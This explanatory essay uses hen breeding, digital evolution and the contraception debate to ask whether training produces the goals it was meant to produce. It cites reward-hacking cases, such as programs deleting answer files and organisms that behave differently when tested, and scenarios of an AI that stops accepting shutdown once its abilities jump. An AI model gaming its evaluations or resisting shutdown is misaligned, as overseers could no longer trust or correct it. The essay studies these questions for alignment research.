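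Some of the successful groups contained several unrelated lineages. In these groups, the lineages that performed the most highly rewarded tasks limited their own reproduction, which let the others survive. The researchers copied each winning group whole, so a lineage that crowded out its partners risked being in a losing group. This depended on keeping the groups separate. When 5% of offspring moved to another group, the average fell from 4.51 kinds of task to 2.99, and at 20% it fell to 2.05.

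### Hens selected by the cage

A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. With hens that share cages, this can go badly wrong, because hens peck each other and sometimes kill and eat each other. Suppose a peaceful hen would lay 240 eggs a year and a bully 260, but each bully reduces the total of every cage-mate by 20. In cages of nine hens:

| Cage | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs per bully | Eggs per cage |
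|---|---|---|---|
| Nine peaceful hens | 240 | – | 2,160 |
| Five peaceful hens, four bullies | 160 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Nine bullies | – | 100 | 900 |

When bullies share a cage with other hens, the bullies lay the most eggs. A breeder who always selects the best individual hens will therefore end up with cages of nine bullies and less than half the eggs. Selecting the best cages instead eliminates the bullies.

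The numbers in the table are invented, but *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a real attempt to breed hens by the cage, which began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed each rooster's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a unit. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that there were nine hens to a cage.

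| Annual figures for the selected line | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, hens that survived for 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs (348 × 0.52). With the improved laying rate but the old survival, they would have laid about 115. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

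Muir also kept hens from an unselected line in individual cages, where they could not peck each other. In generation 6, 9.1% of those hens died, about the same rate as among the selected hens, which lived in groups. Farmers trim hens' beaks to limit injuries, and Muir suggested that the selected hens might no longer need trimming.

Better care over the years could explain some of the fall in deaths in the shared cages, because the unselected hens lived alone. But care is unlikely to explain most of it. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013), Muir recalls that ordinary breeding, which selects individual birds, made survival worse in hens from the same original stock. Those hens laid fewer eggs over the year, pulled out one another's feathers and died more often from pecking and cannibalism. The group-selected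 hens had nearly perfect plumage.

Breeders and hens therefore both did better when Muir switched from selecting individual birds to selecting whole cages. It is harder to judge how much better the hens did, because a criterion based on survival and eggs misses suffering that leaves a hen alive and laying. The hens also still spent their lives in cages.

The 2013 quail experiment showed that even housing can change the effective criterion. Muir and colleagues bred two lines for weight at 43 days using the same statistical method, which estimates a bird's genetic merit partly from the weights of its relatives. Birds that died before weighing counted as zero. The researchers housed one line in groups of 16 birds from the same family and the other in cages where no two birds came from the same family.

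Average weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages. An aggressive quail in a family cage injures its own relatives, which lowers its family's weights and therefore its own estimated merit. In a mixed cage, it injures birds from other families, so its estimated merit doesn't fall.

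When breeders select whole families, fewer families contribute to the next generation, so inbreeding increases and useful genes disappear by chance. Muir and colleagues calculated that breeders could get near-optimal results by giving the group's performance only 20% of the weight in their decisions. They based that figure on estimates for quail, so it might be different for other animals.

### Programs that met the written measure

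Programmers can run selection much faster than poultry breeders. They make many slightly altered copies of a program or a simulated creature, score each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and make further copies of the highest scorers. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand stories of the results. They had asked researchers for surprising cases and chosen the best from 90 submissions, so the collection shows in detail how fitness functions fail but not how often.

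In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures made of connected blocks that could move across simulated ground. Each creature's score was its average speed over ten seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over. Falling scored well because it moves a tall body's centre a long way. When a 20-metre pole topples about its foot, its centre moves about 10 metres sideways, which over ten seconds averages roughly one metre per second, a slow walking pace. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

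Changing the formula doesn't always help on the first try. A later researcher, Peter Krcah, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. Krcah then scored them on how far their initially lowest block rose above the ground. This time a creature evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot high into the air.

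GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate repair by how many tests it passed. In one trial the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

Another GenProg experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One had deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. The other programs then got full marks too, so the deletion gave that program no advantage over them.

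In the most worrying case, digital organisms behaved differently when they were being tested. Charles Ofria, who also worked on the study of task-sharing groups, wanted to stop a population from evolving to copy themselves faster so that he could study something else. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise.

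Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. He changed the test so that its inputs varied like those in the normal environment, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, so among ten such mutants, the chance that at least one would pass was 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

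None of these organisms knew it was being tested or wanted to deceive anyone. Ofria's system deleted mutants that replicated faster in its test, so the only faster mutants left were those whose speed the test had missed. A paperclip-making AI that policed its own copies would face the same problem.

### What happens to things nobody measures

In all these cases, selection compares candidates on a measured effect, and anything else they do matters only if it changes the measurement. Suppose one software repair scores 10 points and does no damage, while another scores 11 and wipes the customer's records. Selection favours the second repair, however valuable the records are. AI researchers call the equivalent problem "reward hacking" when it occurs in training.

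Selection can preserve traits that people value but don't measure. Muir selected for survival and eggs, and his hens also had good plumage, because hens that don't attack each other keep their feathers. Whether selection keeps such a trait depends on how it affects the score. If the trait raises the score, selection favours it. If it lowers the score even slightly, selection tends to remove it, as in the example of the AI lineage that grew half a percentage point more slowly because it looked after people. If it has no effect, whether it persists is a matter of chance.

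An easily reached loophole is more dangerous than an obscure one because evolution will probably find it first. Lehman and colleagues think exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended job. Falling over, for example, takes much less coordination than walking. But the easiest solution can also be a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected a well-known design that steers by small corrections. Many of the robots spun their way there instead. A huge range of settings produced spinning, while the expected design needed finely balanced ones. The spinning robots also coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual machines, and got stuck in corners less often.

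Some criteria work well from the start. Peter Bentley evolved several good tables after professional designers told him that evolution could never invent one. He scored designs on criteria such as whether the top was flat, whether the table stayed upright with a weight on it and whether it was light enough to carry. Somebody built one of the tables, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. Those few criteria cover most of what people want from a table. Breeders who select animals for tameness also measure something close to what they want.

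The experiments strongly support the claim that selection doesn't by itself favour what humans want, but they don't support the idea that every criterion will fail. The same species of beetle became more or less cannibalistic depending on which groups Wade kept, and hens from one original stock became safer or more dangerous to each other depending on whether the breeder scored whole cages or individual birds. If AI systems resemble these cases, whether they come to value what humans want depends a lot on how much of what people care about affects the score used to select them.

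Much also depends on whether people get a second try. Sims's creatures eventually walked and swam, and GenProg repaired programs once its users had closed the loopholes. But when another team evolved arrangements of carbon atoms to have low energy, the first results piled all the atoms onto a single point. The physicists corrected their model, the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

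All these corrections came after somebody noticed a problem. A creature that falls over is easy to spot on a screen, but Ofria's organisms passed the test designed to catch them. He discovered the problem only because he could also measure how fast they copied themselves outside the test.

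## Contraception and whether humans defy natural selection

Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass a test without wanting anything. Humans do want things, and natural selection produced them too, so writers on AI risk often use people as their main example of how an intelligent creature's goals relate to the process that made it. Kaj Sotala set out the usual argument, in order to attack it, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*:

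1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans didn't end up pursuing genetic fitness. They use contraception, for example.
3. So even if developers optimise an AI for human values, they shouldn't expect it to pursue human values.

The argument's literal conclusion is only that training for a goal doesn't guarantee getting it. Many people who use the argument want to support a stronger claim, that an AI's goals will probably end up far from what its developers intended.

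### Drives in place of a goal

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. People also have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and sex is pleasurable whether or not it could lead to a baby. Selection left our ancestors with a collection of drives that usually led to surviving children in their environment.

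The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called organisms "adaptation-executers" and contrasted them with "fitness-maximizers", and Yudkowsky made the contrast well known among AI researchers in 2007. Biologists had often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness, but according to a comment on Nate Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), few took this seriously as a description of how animals decide. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste buds, which still reward sugar and fat because calories were scarce when taste evolved. If taste followed fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

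One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post rejected its contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness. The reader argued that an animal maximises its expected fitness by executing its adaptations, just as Deep Blue chooses good chess moves by executing instructions, although the animal's expectations may be wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. Others replied that a theory this flexible fits any behaviour, including a person's firm decision never to have children. Saying that people follow particular drives is more informative, because it predicts that they will still want sex when it can't produce a child.

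These drives are proxies: each went along with reproductive success during selection, and people now pursue it for its own sake. How well a proxy works depends on the environment. Suppose that one sexual act in 200 leads to a surviving child, and that three couples differ both in how often they have sex and in how many children they would choose to have. Suppose also that contraception prevents all but one in 200 of the births that would otherwise happen, and that couples stop using it only to have a child they want:

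| Couple | Acts over the fertile years | Children without contraception | Children they would choose | Children with contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2 | 3 | 3.01 |
| B | 800 | 4 | 1 | 1.02 |
| C | 1,200 | 6 | 2 | 2.03 |

Without contraception, every 400 extra sex acts add two children, so a gene for a stronger sex drive would spread quickly. Contraception reduces that to a hundredth of a child. The couples want sex exactly as much as before, but their sex drive has 200 times less effect on how many children they have. Couple A has the least sex but now has the most children, because they want the most children.

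This means that contraception creates a new selection pressure. In the comments on Soares's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky argued that evolution will now select directly for wanting children, and that within a few generations the only people alive will be descendants of people who wanted them. The direction seems right, but the timing is optimistic. Suppose a heritable variant gives its carriers 2.2 children on average while everyone else has 2.0, and treat inheritance as simple copying. Starting from 1% of the population, the variant reaches half after

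*n = ln(99) / ln(2.2/2.0) ≈ 48 generations*

or about 1,200 years. Even if carriers had three children to everyone else's two, it would take about 280 years. People can invent a great deal in that time. AI developers can retrain a system much faster than that, provided they notice a problem and still control the system.

### Base and mesa-objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave AI researchers a vocabulary for this problem. Training is an optimisation process, and the network it produces may itself be an optimiser. For instance, a network that plays a game might search through possible plans for one that scores well by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the measure used in training, and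 the mesa-objective is the standard the network uses in its own search.

| | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimiser | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Base objective | Inclusive genetic fitness, to a first approximation | The measure of error or reward |
| Mesa-optimiser | A person making plans | A trained network that searches through plans |
| Mesa-objective | Sex, food, status, children and much else | Possibly different from the base objective |

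A mesa-objective has to produce good scores during training, because otherwise training would have changed it. But several objectives may do that equally well. Someone who watched the three couples only before contraception existed couldn't have told whether they wanted sex or children, since the same behaviour produced both. The difference became visible once people could have sex without having children. AI researchers call it inner misalignment when a trained system pursues goals other than the objective it was trained on.

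Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms aren't trying to achieve anything. Plants have been through as much selection as people have, but an oak has no mesa-objective that could differ from fitness. The human example is therefore relevant only to AI systems that pursue goals in some recognisable way. It applies much better to an agent that plans and carries out a week's work than to a program that labels photographs.

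### Sperm banks and children without DNA

In a 2022 post, Soares separates two claims that people had conflated when arguing with him. The weaker claim is that humans aren't literally maximising genetic fitness and often trade it off against other things. The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

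Soares supports the modest claim with a thought experiment. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that does more for your fitness. They will also adjust your attractiveness so that the change doesn't put off potential mates. A fitness maximiser would agree at once, but Soares expects that most people wouldn't.

Sperm banks have to pay donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Yet a man with two children who fathered another 100 through donation would have 51 times as many, each as closely related to him as the first two. Women could in principle do something similar by having their eggs removed and finding other women to carry the pregnancies. Ben Pace, another commenter on the 2022 post, imagined that in a world of real fitness maximisers, rich women would pay poor women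 to carry thousands of their children. Tekofsky replied that any woman who tried this would face a severe backlash, which might also harm her children's prospects. The backlash may explain why a particular rich woman doesn't do it, but it hardly explains why so few people seem to regret the lost opportunity.

Tekofsky also pointed out that parents may have fewer children in order to give each a better start. This can raise fitness where many children die young. In a rich country almost all children survive to adulthood, so the same spending would probably produce more descendants if parents spread it over more children. Rob Bensinger added that someone trying to maximise fitness would at least be tempted to have many poor children, if those children went on to have larger families. People in rich countries therefore do not seem to be maximising their fitness.

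The stronger claim is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares summarised the argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast using the example of food. Our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty things led them to eat healthily, but once people invented fast food and Oreos, the small gap between eating what they liked and eating healthily became large. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI systems that are helpful now. He has also argued that the change could come suddenly, which he calls a "sharp left turn".

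SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the chapter's main example is ice cream, which people often prefer to salted bear fat with honey even though the bear fat has more calories. Some people also choose the sweetener sucralose. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues in response that selection favoured reproduction, and that eating calories was only a means to it. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so someone who switches to sucralose is probably getting closer to what selection favoured. People also don't want unlimited amounts of sucralose. The review seems right about the sweetener. Sugar is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares, since it still appeals to people where eating more of it does harm, though even there people noticed the damage and did something about it.

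Other readers objected that many people want children. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that birth rates fell in every world region between 1950 and 2023, and that in the most industrialised regions they went from roughly three or four births per woman to two or fewer. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, making the child immune to every illness without changing their personality. They expect that parents almost everywhere would eventually accept it, which would mean that parents love their children and don't much care about the genes. An AI that cared about friendliness as people care about genetic fitness might likewise invent something that satisfied the AI but was worthless to humans. Soares called such inventions "goodness-condoms" in a 2022 post.

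Nobody has run this experiment, and the prediction concerns parents' response to a technology that may never exist. TurnTrout, commenting on Soares's post, also objected that inclusive genetic fitness is too poorly defined for such cases. Still, it's hard to imagine many parents refusing a safe cure for everything because it would end their genetic line.

The inference to AI is less certain. Soares argues that hard optimisation exaggerates small mismatches, because the best way to satisfy one goal is often an extreme that does badly on a slightly different goal. For example, a taste for sugar can do people little harm when they have only a few berries, but much more when they have a confectionery industry. How far this applies to AI depends on how large the mismatch is and how extreme the system's options become. The history of contraception provides no estimate of either.

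*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares judging people by whether they maximise fitness in every environment. Selection acted only on our ancestors' behaviour in the environments they lived in, much as training acts on a model's behaviour in the tasks its developers choose. On this view, their standard is like criticising a language model for not trying to maximise its reward everywhere. This is a fair reason to doubt that the human "failure" was surprising. It doesn't remove the worry, because the argument is about how AI will behave in situations that its developers didn't include in training, and people will use it in such situations.

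Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* lists several ways gradient descent differs from natural selection, and advises care with even narrow biological analogies.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala's objection goes deeper, because he denies that evolution optimised humans for fitness in the sense the argument needs. He imagines breeding moths for pale wings. Among 100 moths, 120 copies of a colour gene are the pale version and 80 are the dark version. The breeder lets all the palest moths reproduce, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. If each of these contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the totals are:

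| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The pale version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%, but the breeder wanted pale moths and never considered fitness. The numbers 45 and 32.5 only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured one colour.

Sotala thinks the same description fits when birds do the choosing. In sooty English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see and became common. When the air got cleaner, pale moths returned. Saying that evolution optimised the moths for fitness throughout makes this sound like steady progress towards one thing, but the favoured colour reversed. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If a few bushes grow trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all use energy to grow wood that they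 could have used to grow fruit.

Sotala would compare modern people with the traits that selection favoured, which makes their behaviour look much more consistent with selection. People still want sex, get jealous, and go to great trouble to keep their children alive. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of respondents had or wanted children.

Sotala also disputes that family planning is new. Some foraging peoples limit their families through infanticide, and a newborn will die if nobody looks after it, so sex drive alone was never enough to produce descendants. In the table of couples, this means that the number of children people wanted already mattered to some extent before contraception. Children are more of a burden to foragers than to farmers, and foragers have smaller families, so selection could have produced a preference for fewer children in some circumstances. Sotala concludes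 that human evolution may be weak evidence *for* expecting an AI to keep the values it was trained on, since training it to care about people is more like selecting humans to care about their offspring than like optimising them for fitness.

Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Birth control made it far easier to avoid having children, and the falling birth rates are hard to dismiss as a continuation of earlier human behavior.

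The most detailed reply to Sotala accepted most of his biology but argued that the analogy still holds. Whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce becomes more common, so survival and reproduction, rather than either colour, explain the shift in both directions. A breeder's preference for a colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild the environment determines which colour does well.

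The argument requires only that old drives have new consequences. Abstract drives are especially likely to have them because they don't specify what a person should do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people acting from familiar motives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death eradicated smallpox. The reply applied this to AI by imagining a system that has some strange goal and makes people happy throughout training because they would otherwise switch it off. If people lose the ability to switch it off, the same goal might lead it to do something terrible.

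In response, Sotala distinguished a weak version of the argument from a strong one. The weak version is that a drive keeps operating when circumstances change, even if it no longer achieves what it once did, so developers have no particular reason to expect an AI to keep serving their purpose in new circumstances. He agreed with this. The strong version is that human history gives a good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its purpose that the purpose becomes unrecognisable. He rejected this, arguing that ancient and modern people aren't that different. Someone from a distant century could have followed a story about heroes who wiped out a disease, and might have cheered for them.

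The replier answered that the weak version was the whole argument and was sufficient. It does show that good behaviour in training doesn't settle how a system will behave later, but that lack of assurance isn't a forecast of bad behaviour. The example with the switch adds something important, a strange goal that training failed to remove, and neither moths nor condoms show how often training produces such goals.

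### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell also disputes the argument, but he accepts that evolution had something like a target and thinks humans hit it spectacularly. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he measures a species' success by the number of copies of its genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. With about eight billion people alive, that would mean a typical great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members.

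He reasons that human brains have been reshaping the world towards what they want for about 10,000 years. If those wants had conflicted badly with fitness, humans should now score badly on fitness. They score extremely well, so the conflict must have had little effect. Cannell adds that wants and fitness never needed to agree perfectly. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks the best way for such a brain to promote its genes is to pursue a complicated set of proxies.

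TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous writer, replied that Cannell was judging the wrong thing, because the selection that shaped human minds acted mostly on differences between humans, and today most people knowingly pass up chances to leave more copies of their genes. Cannell answered that individual failure is normal, since in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and that it makes no difference to selection whether an individual dies young or decides against children. TekhneMakre thought the difference matters a lot, because the decision shows what the person is trying to do.

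A species' population size is a poor guide to what selection favoured within the species, or to what its members want. Births per woman fell between 1950 and 2023 while the number of people roughly tripled, largely because far fewer children died. Total numbers can therefore rise while people's interest in reproducing declines. The ordinary RNA in Spiegelman's mixture also multiplied the whole time, even though selection was working against it.

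Cannell's argument works better as an answer to the practical worry. If future AIs benefited humanity as much as humans have so far benefited human genes, most people would be delighted, whatever the AIs were trying to do. TekhneMakre replied that the benefit to genes may be a side effect: people develop technology for their own reasons, it makes them more powerful, and for a while there are more copies of their DNA. Cannell objected that "for a while" assumes the conclusion and that only the historical record should count.

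But even the historical record doesn't carry over easily to AI. A person can't enjoy ice cream or become famous without a living human body, and nearly every cell in that body contains the person's genes. Keeping people alive and well therefore preserved their genes automatically. An AI's goals might have no such connection with human bodies, and then achieving them wouldn't benefit us unless the AI cared about us or needed us.

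Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AIs. A population can do well by some standard even when most of its members don't care about it, because their differences average out. He thinks the right comparison for one AI suddenly taking over is a single medieval person taking over the world by magic. He put the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at between 50% and 90%, and considered the remaining 10% to 50% a high risk of doom.

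During the dialogue, TekhneMakre dropped one part of the original argument, conceding that people can't really be misaligned with evolution because it doesn't plan or have goals for the distant future. TekhneMakre proposed "selection-misaligned" for a planner that was selected for one thing but pursues another, and "values-misaligned" for an agent that tramples on the goals of the agent that made it. Humans are at most selection-misaligned. People fear that AI will be values-misaligned, so anyone using the human example has to argue that selection for one thing can produce an agent that tramples on its makers' goals. TekhneMakre thought it could, and took the human case as evidence.

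### A goal nobody had thought of

In the comments on Soares's post, Quintin Pope offered a different explanation of why people don't want to maximise their fitness. He argued that evolution could change how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but that each person's values form during their own lifetime. Selection could have favoured people who valued inclusive genetic fitness only if some of our ancestors had the concept, and none did. Pope compared this to getting an aeroplane to a particular airport when you don't know where the airport is and can only choose the shape of the fuselage before take-off.

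If that is the explanation, the human case provides little evidence about AI. A language model learns what people value from the text it trains on, so its developers can reward behaviour based on concepts it already has. Pope concluded that we can learn almost nothing from analogies with evolution about whether to worry about inner misalignment.

James Payor disagreed about our ancestors. He thought they had some sense of how many descendants they had or how powerful their family was, and he noticed some of these concerns among his own values. Pope replied that such ideas are related to fitness but aren't the same thing, and that people tend to value them more than fitness itself. The evidence favours Pope at least slightly, since people still want things our ancestors could think about, such as children and family standing.

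But having a concept doesn't mean being motivated by it. In their supplement on AIs and evolved species, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a model can predict friendly behaviour without being friendly, just as you can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. The much more optimistic post on selective breeding grants that a model may understand human welfare without caring about it, but its writer thinks further training can largely connect the two.

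Biologists have had a precise definition of inclusive fitness since Hamilton's 1964 papers, but they haven't donated to sperm banks in large numbers. This shows that learning about a goal after other motives are in place doesn't make people adopt it. We can't infer what would have happened if humans had had the concept while those motives were forming, because they never did. Language models differ in this respect, since developers usually train them to be helpful after training them on what people write about helping.

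### What one case adds

People can worry about how a trained system will behave in new situations without appealing to evolution, since several goals may fit its behaviour in training. Suppose developers reward a model for truthful answers to questions they can check. They might get a truthful model, or one that tells the truth only where they can check. Ben Garfinkel asked whether humans caring about more than their genes adds anything to this abstract worry.

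He thought that it didn't, and that he would have been more worried if humans had turned out to care only about genetic fitness. A species that sacrificed everything to one abstract score would resemble the paperclip-maker. Garfinkel suggested looking at the rest of human motivation too, and gave violence as an example. Our ancestors were often killed or shunned for killing at random, but violence sometimes benefited them. High estimates put the average at about one killing for every four ancestors. Most people today are strongly reluctant to kill, even in situations their ancestors never faced.

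Strong enough incentives can overcome people's reluctance to kill, a small minority hardly feel it, and it weakens when the method is unfamiliar, so launching a drone strike is easier than killing somebody with a rock. Garfinkel gave human evolution "a B-" as a model for rewarding AIs for not murdering people. A respondent called even that too generous unless AI training resembled our ancestors' situations, and thought the example of human evolution was hardly evidence of anything once someone had accepted the abstract argument. The example might still be useful against anyone who assumes that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the intended one.

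Contraception is a single counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that selecting hard for a result always produces minds that want that result. It is weaker evidence of how often selection fails to produce such minds. Suppose you start by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so your best estimate is 50%. After one failure in one trial, the estimate rises to 67%, and there is still a one in four chance that the true rate is below 50%. This calculation also treats human evolution as a random draw from the same pool as the training of AI systems, which is a strong assumption.

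Whether humans count as even one failure depends on which goals one considers. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight argues that successes and failures at narrower goals should be treated differently. Selection favoured reproduction and did not specifically target avoiding rotting smells, but people do avoid them, so a process that had targeted this would presumably have done at least as well. If people lack some trait, it may only mean that the trait didn't matter much for reproduction. The conclusion also depends on which narrower goals one chooses, since a pessimist can choose contraception and an optimist can choose parental love.

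People also judge natural selection by values that came from it. Few regard a preference for friendship or music over maximum reproduction as a failure. An AI with strange goals might be just as content with them, but that would not help the people whose goals it dropped.

Survivorship bias also weakens Cannell's evidence of success. If half of all intelligent species that invented contraception died out within a few centuries, everyone still around to discuss it would belong to a species that had done well so far. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago, and birth rates may yet recover or keep falling.

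## The rise of human culture and the comparison with gradient descent

People used the same inventiveness to develop the contraceptive pill and to reach the Moon. About 100,000 years ago, or 5,000 generations, people already had roughly the brains they have now, and they made stone tools. Since then, with little genetic change, they have developed farming, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI systems could make a similar jump, their good behaviour beforehand might be a poor guide to their behaviour afterwards.

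### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts such a jump, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects some team's AI will eventually generalise so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology and can threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It wouldn't need separate training in each skill, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because reasoning abilities that had evolved for other purposes also worked on rockets.

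Soares doesn't expect the AI's good behaviour to last. He compares the AI to humans, who kept their old drives even after they became able to reason about genetic fitness.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment (getting an AI to do what its developers intend) was easy. Then the AI's abilities jump. What it learned about weighing evidence still works, but its habit of accepting shutdown doesn't last, because it can now work out that being switched off would interfere with its goals.

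Soares thinks the two lessons fare differently because almost every task rewards accurate thinking. The same arithmetic works for any bag of apples, so systems with very different training should converge on similar ways of reasoning. Their goals have no similar reason to converge, since accurate thinking helps an AI make paperclips as much as it helps an AI look after people. An AI with false beliefs about bridges will see its bridges fall down, but it gets no similar correction for wanting the wrong thing.

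This part of the argument doesn't depend on evolution, and it seems right about what the world corrects. But people can correct an AI too, so Soares's argument also requires the jump to put the AI beyond their correction. Human history is a large part of his case for expecting a jump, and he offers few ways to test the prediction early. He doesn't count language models' good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He also admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify those thresholds in advance.

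### Learning that died with the learner

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. The essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

An animal learns throughout its life. In Pope's account, all of that learning disappears when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Humans found a way round this by teaching one another, so each generation could start from some of what the last one knew. Pope estimates the effect by supposing that a brain changes itself only twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about

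*2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion*

changes in the time natural selection takes to adjust the species' genes once. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn gets passed on, culture still advances more than 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The calculation treats one change in a brain as equivalent to one generation of selection, but nobody knows the true ratio. Pope suspects that the brain's changes count for more. Even if each counted for only a thousandth of a generation, culture would still be over 100 times faster.

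On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, with no sudden leap, but the improvement made little difference while each generation had to start learning from scratch. AI developers don't have a similar waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing into a single large training run. They don't let a network learn for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the program that produces the next network.

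Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which seems to lose what earlier models learned. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computing than the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much computing as the newest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on), so even perfect reuse would save little. AI researchers have also tried training with two levels of learning, one inside the other. One method gave the inner level 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level.

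Pope says a developer could repeat evolution's jump by the same mechanism only by deliberately building an inner learner whose rewards did not include human values, giving it billions of times the resources of the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would have no reason to conclude that cars in general tend to explode.

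Pope's history may be too simple. A reader of his essay pointed out that people seem to have made two jumps, one when they became far more capable than other early humans and another when they took up farming. The spread of teaching might explain the first, but people had been teaching their children long before the second. One could reply that farming led to larger populations and eventually to writing, which let people pass on even more knowledge.

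Other animals also aren't as cut off from their elders as Pope suggests. Young monkeys and apes learn by watching adults, so some knowledge passed between generations long before humans existed. Something else may have set off the human jump, such as language or the control of fire. If the jump depended on one discovery, we can be less sure that nothing similar lies ahead for AI.

### How much an explained jump is worth

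Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's conditions are stricter than they need to be. An inner learner would be just as dangerous if developers created it by accident. It would need only enough resources to be better at whatever matters, not billions of times more. Supervision could also exist and still fail. Reproduction, for example, has always limited which cultures last, since a sect whose members have no children must keep recruiting. Mowshowitz thinks this limit worked better when cultures changed slowly. He also draws a lesson from the hubcap example. If the world's leading carmaker had been fitting landmines, that would be worth knowing before trusting other companies to build safe machines.

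Mowshowitz objects mainly to the words "no evidence". He says that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and most people consciously pursued genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to have different expectations of AI. The history that actually happened must therefore be some evidence about what to expect from AI.

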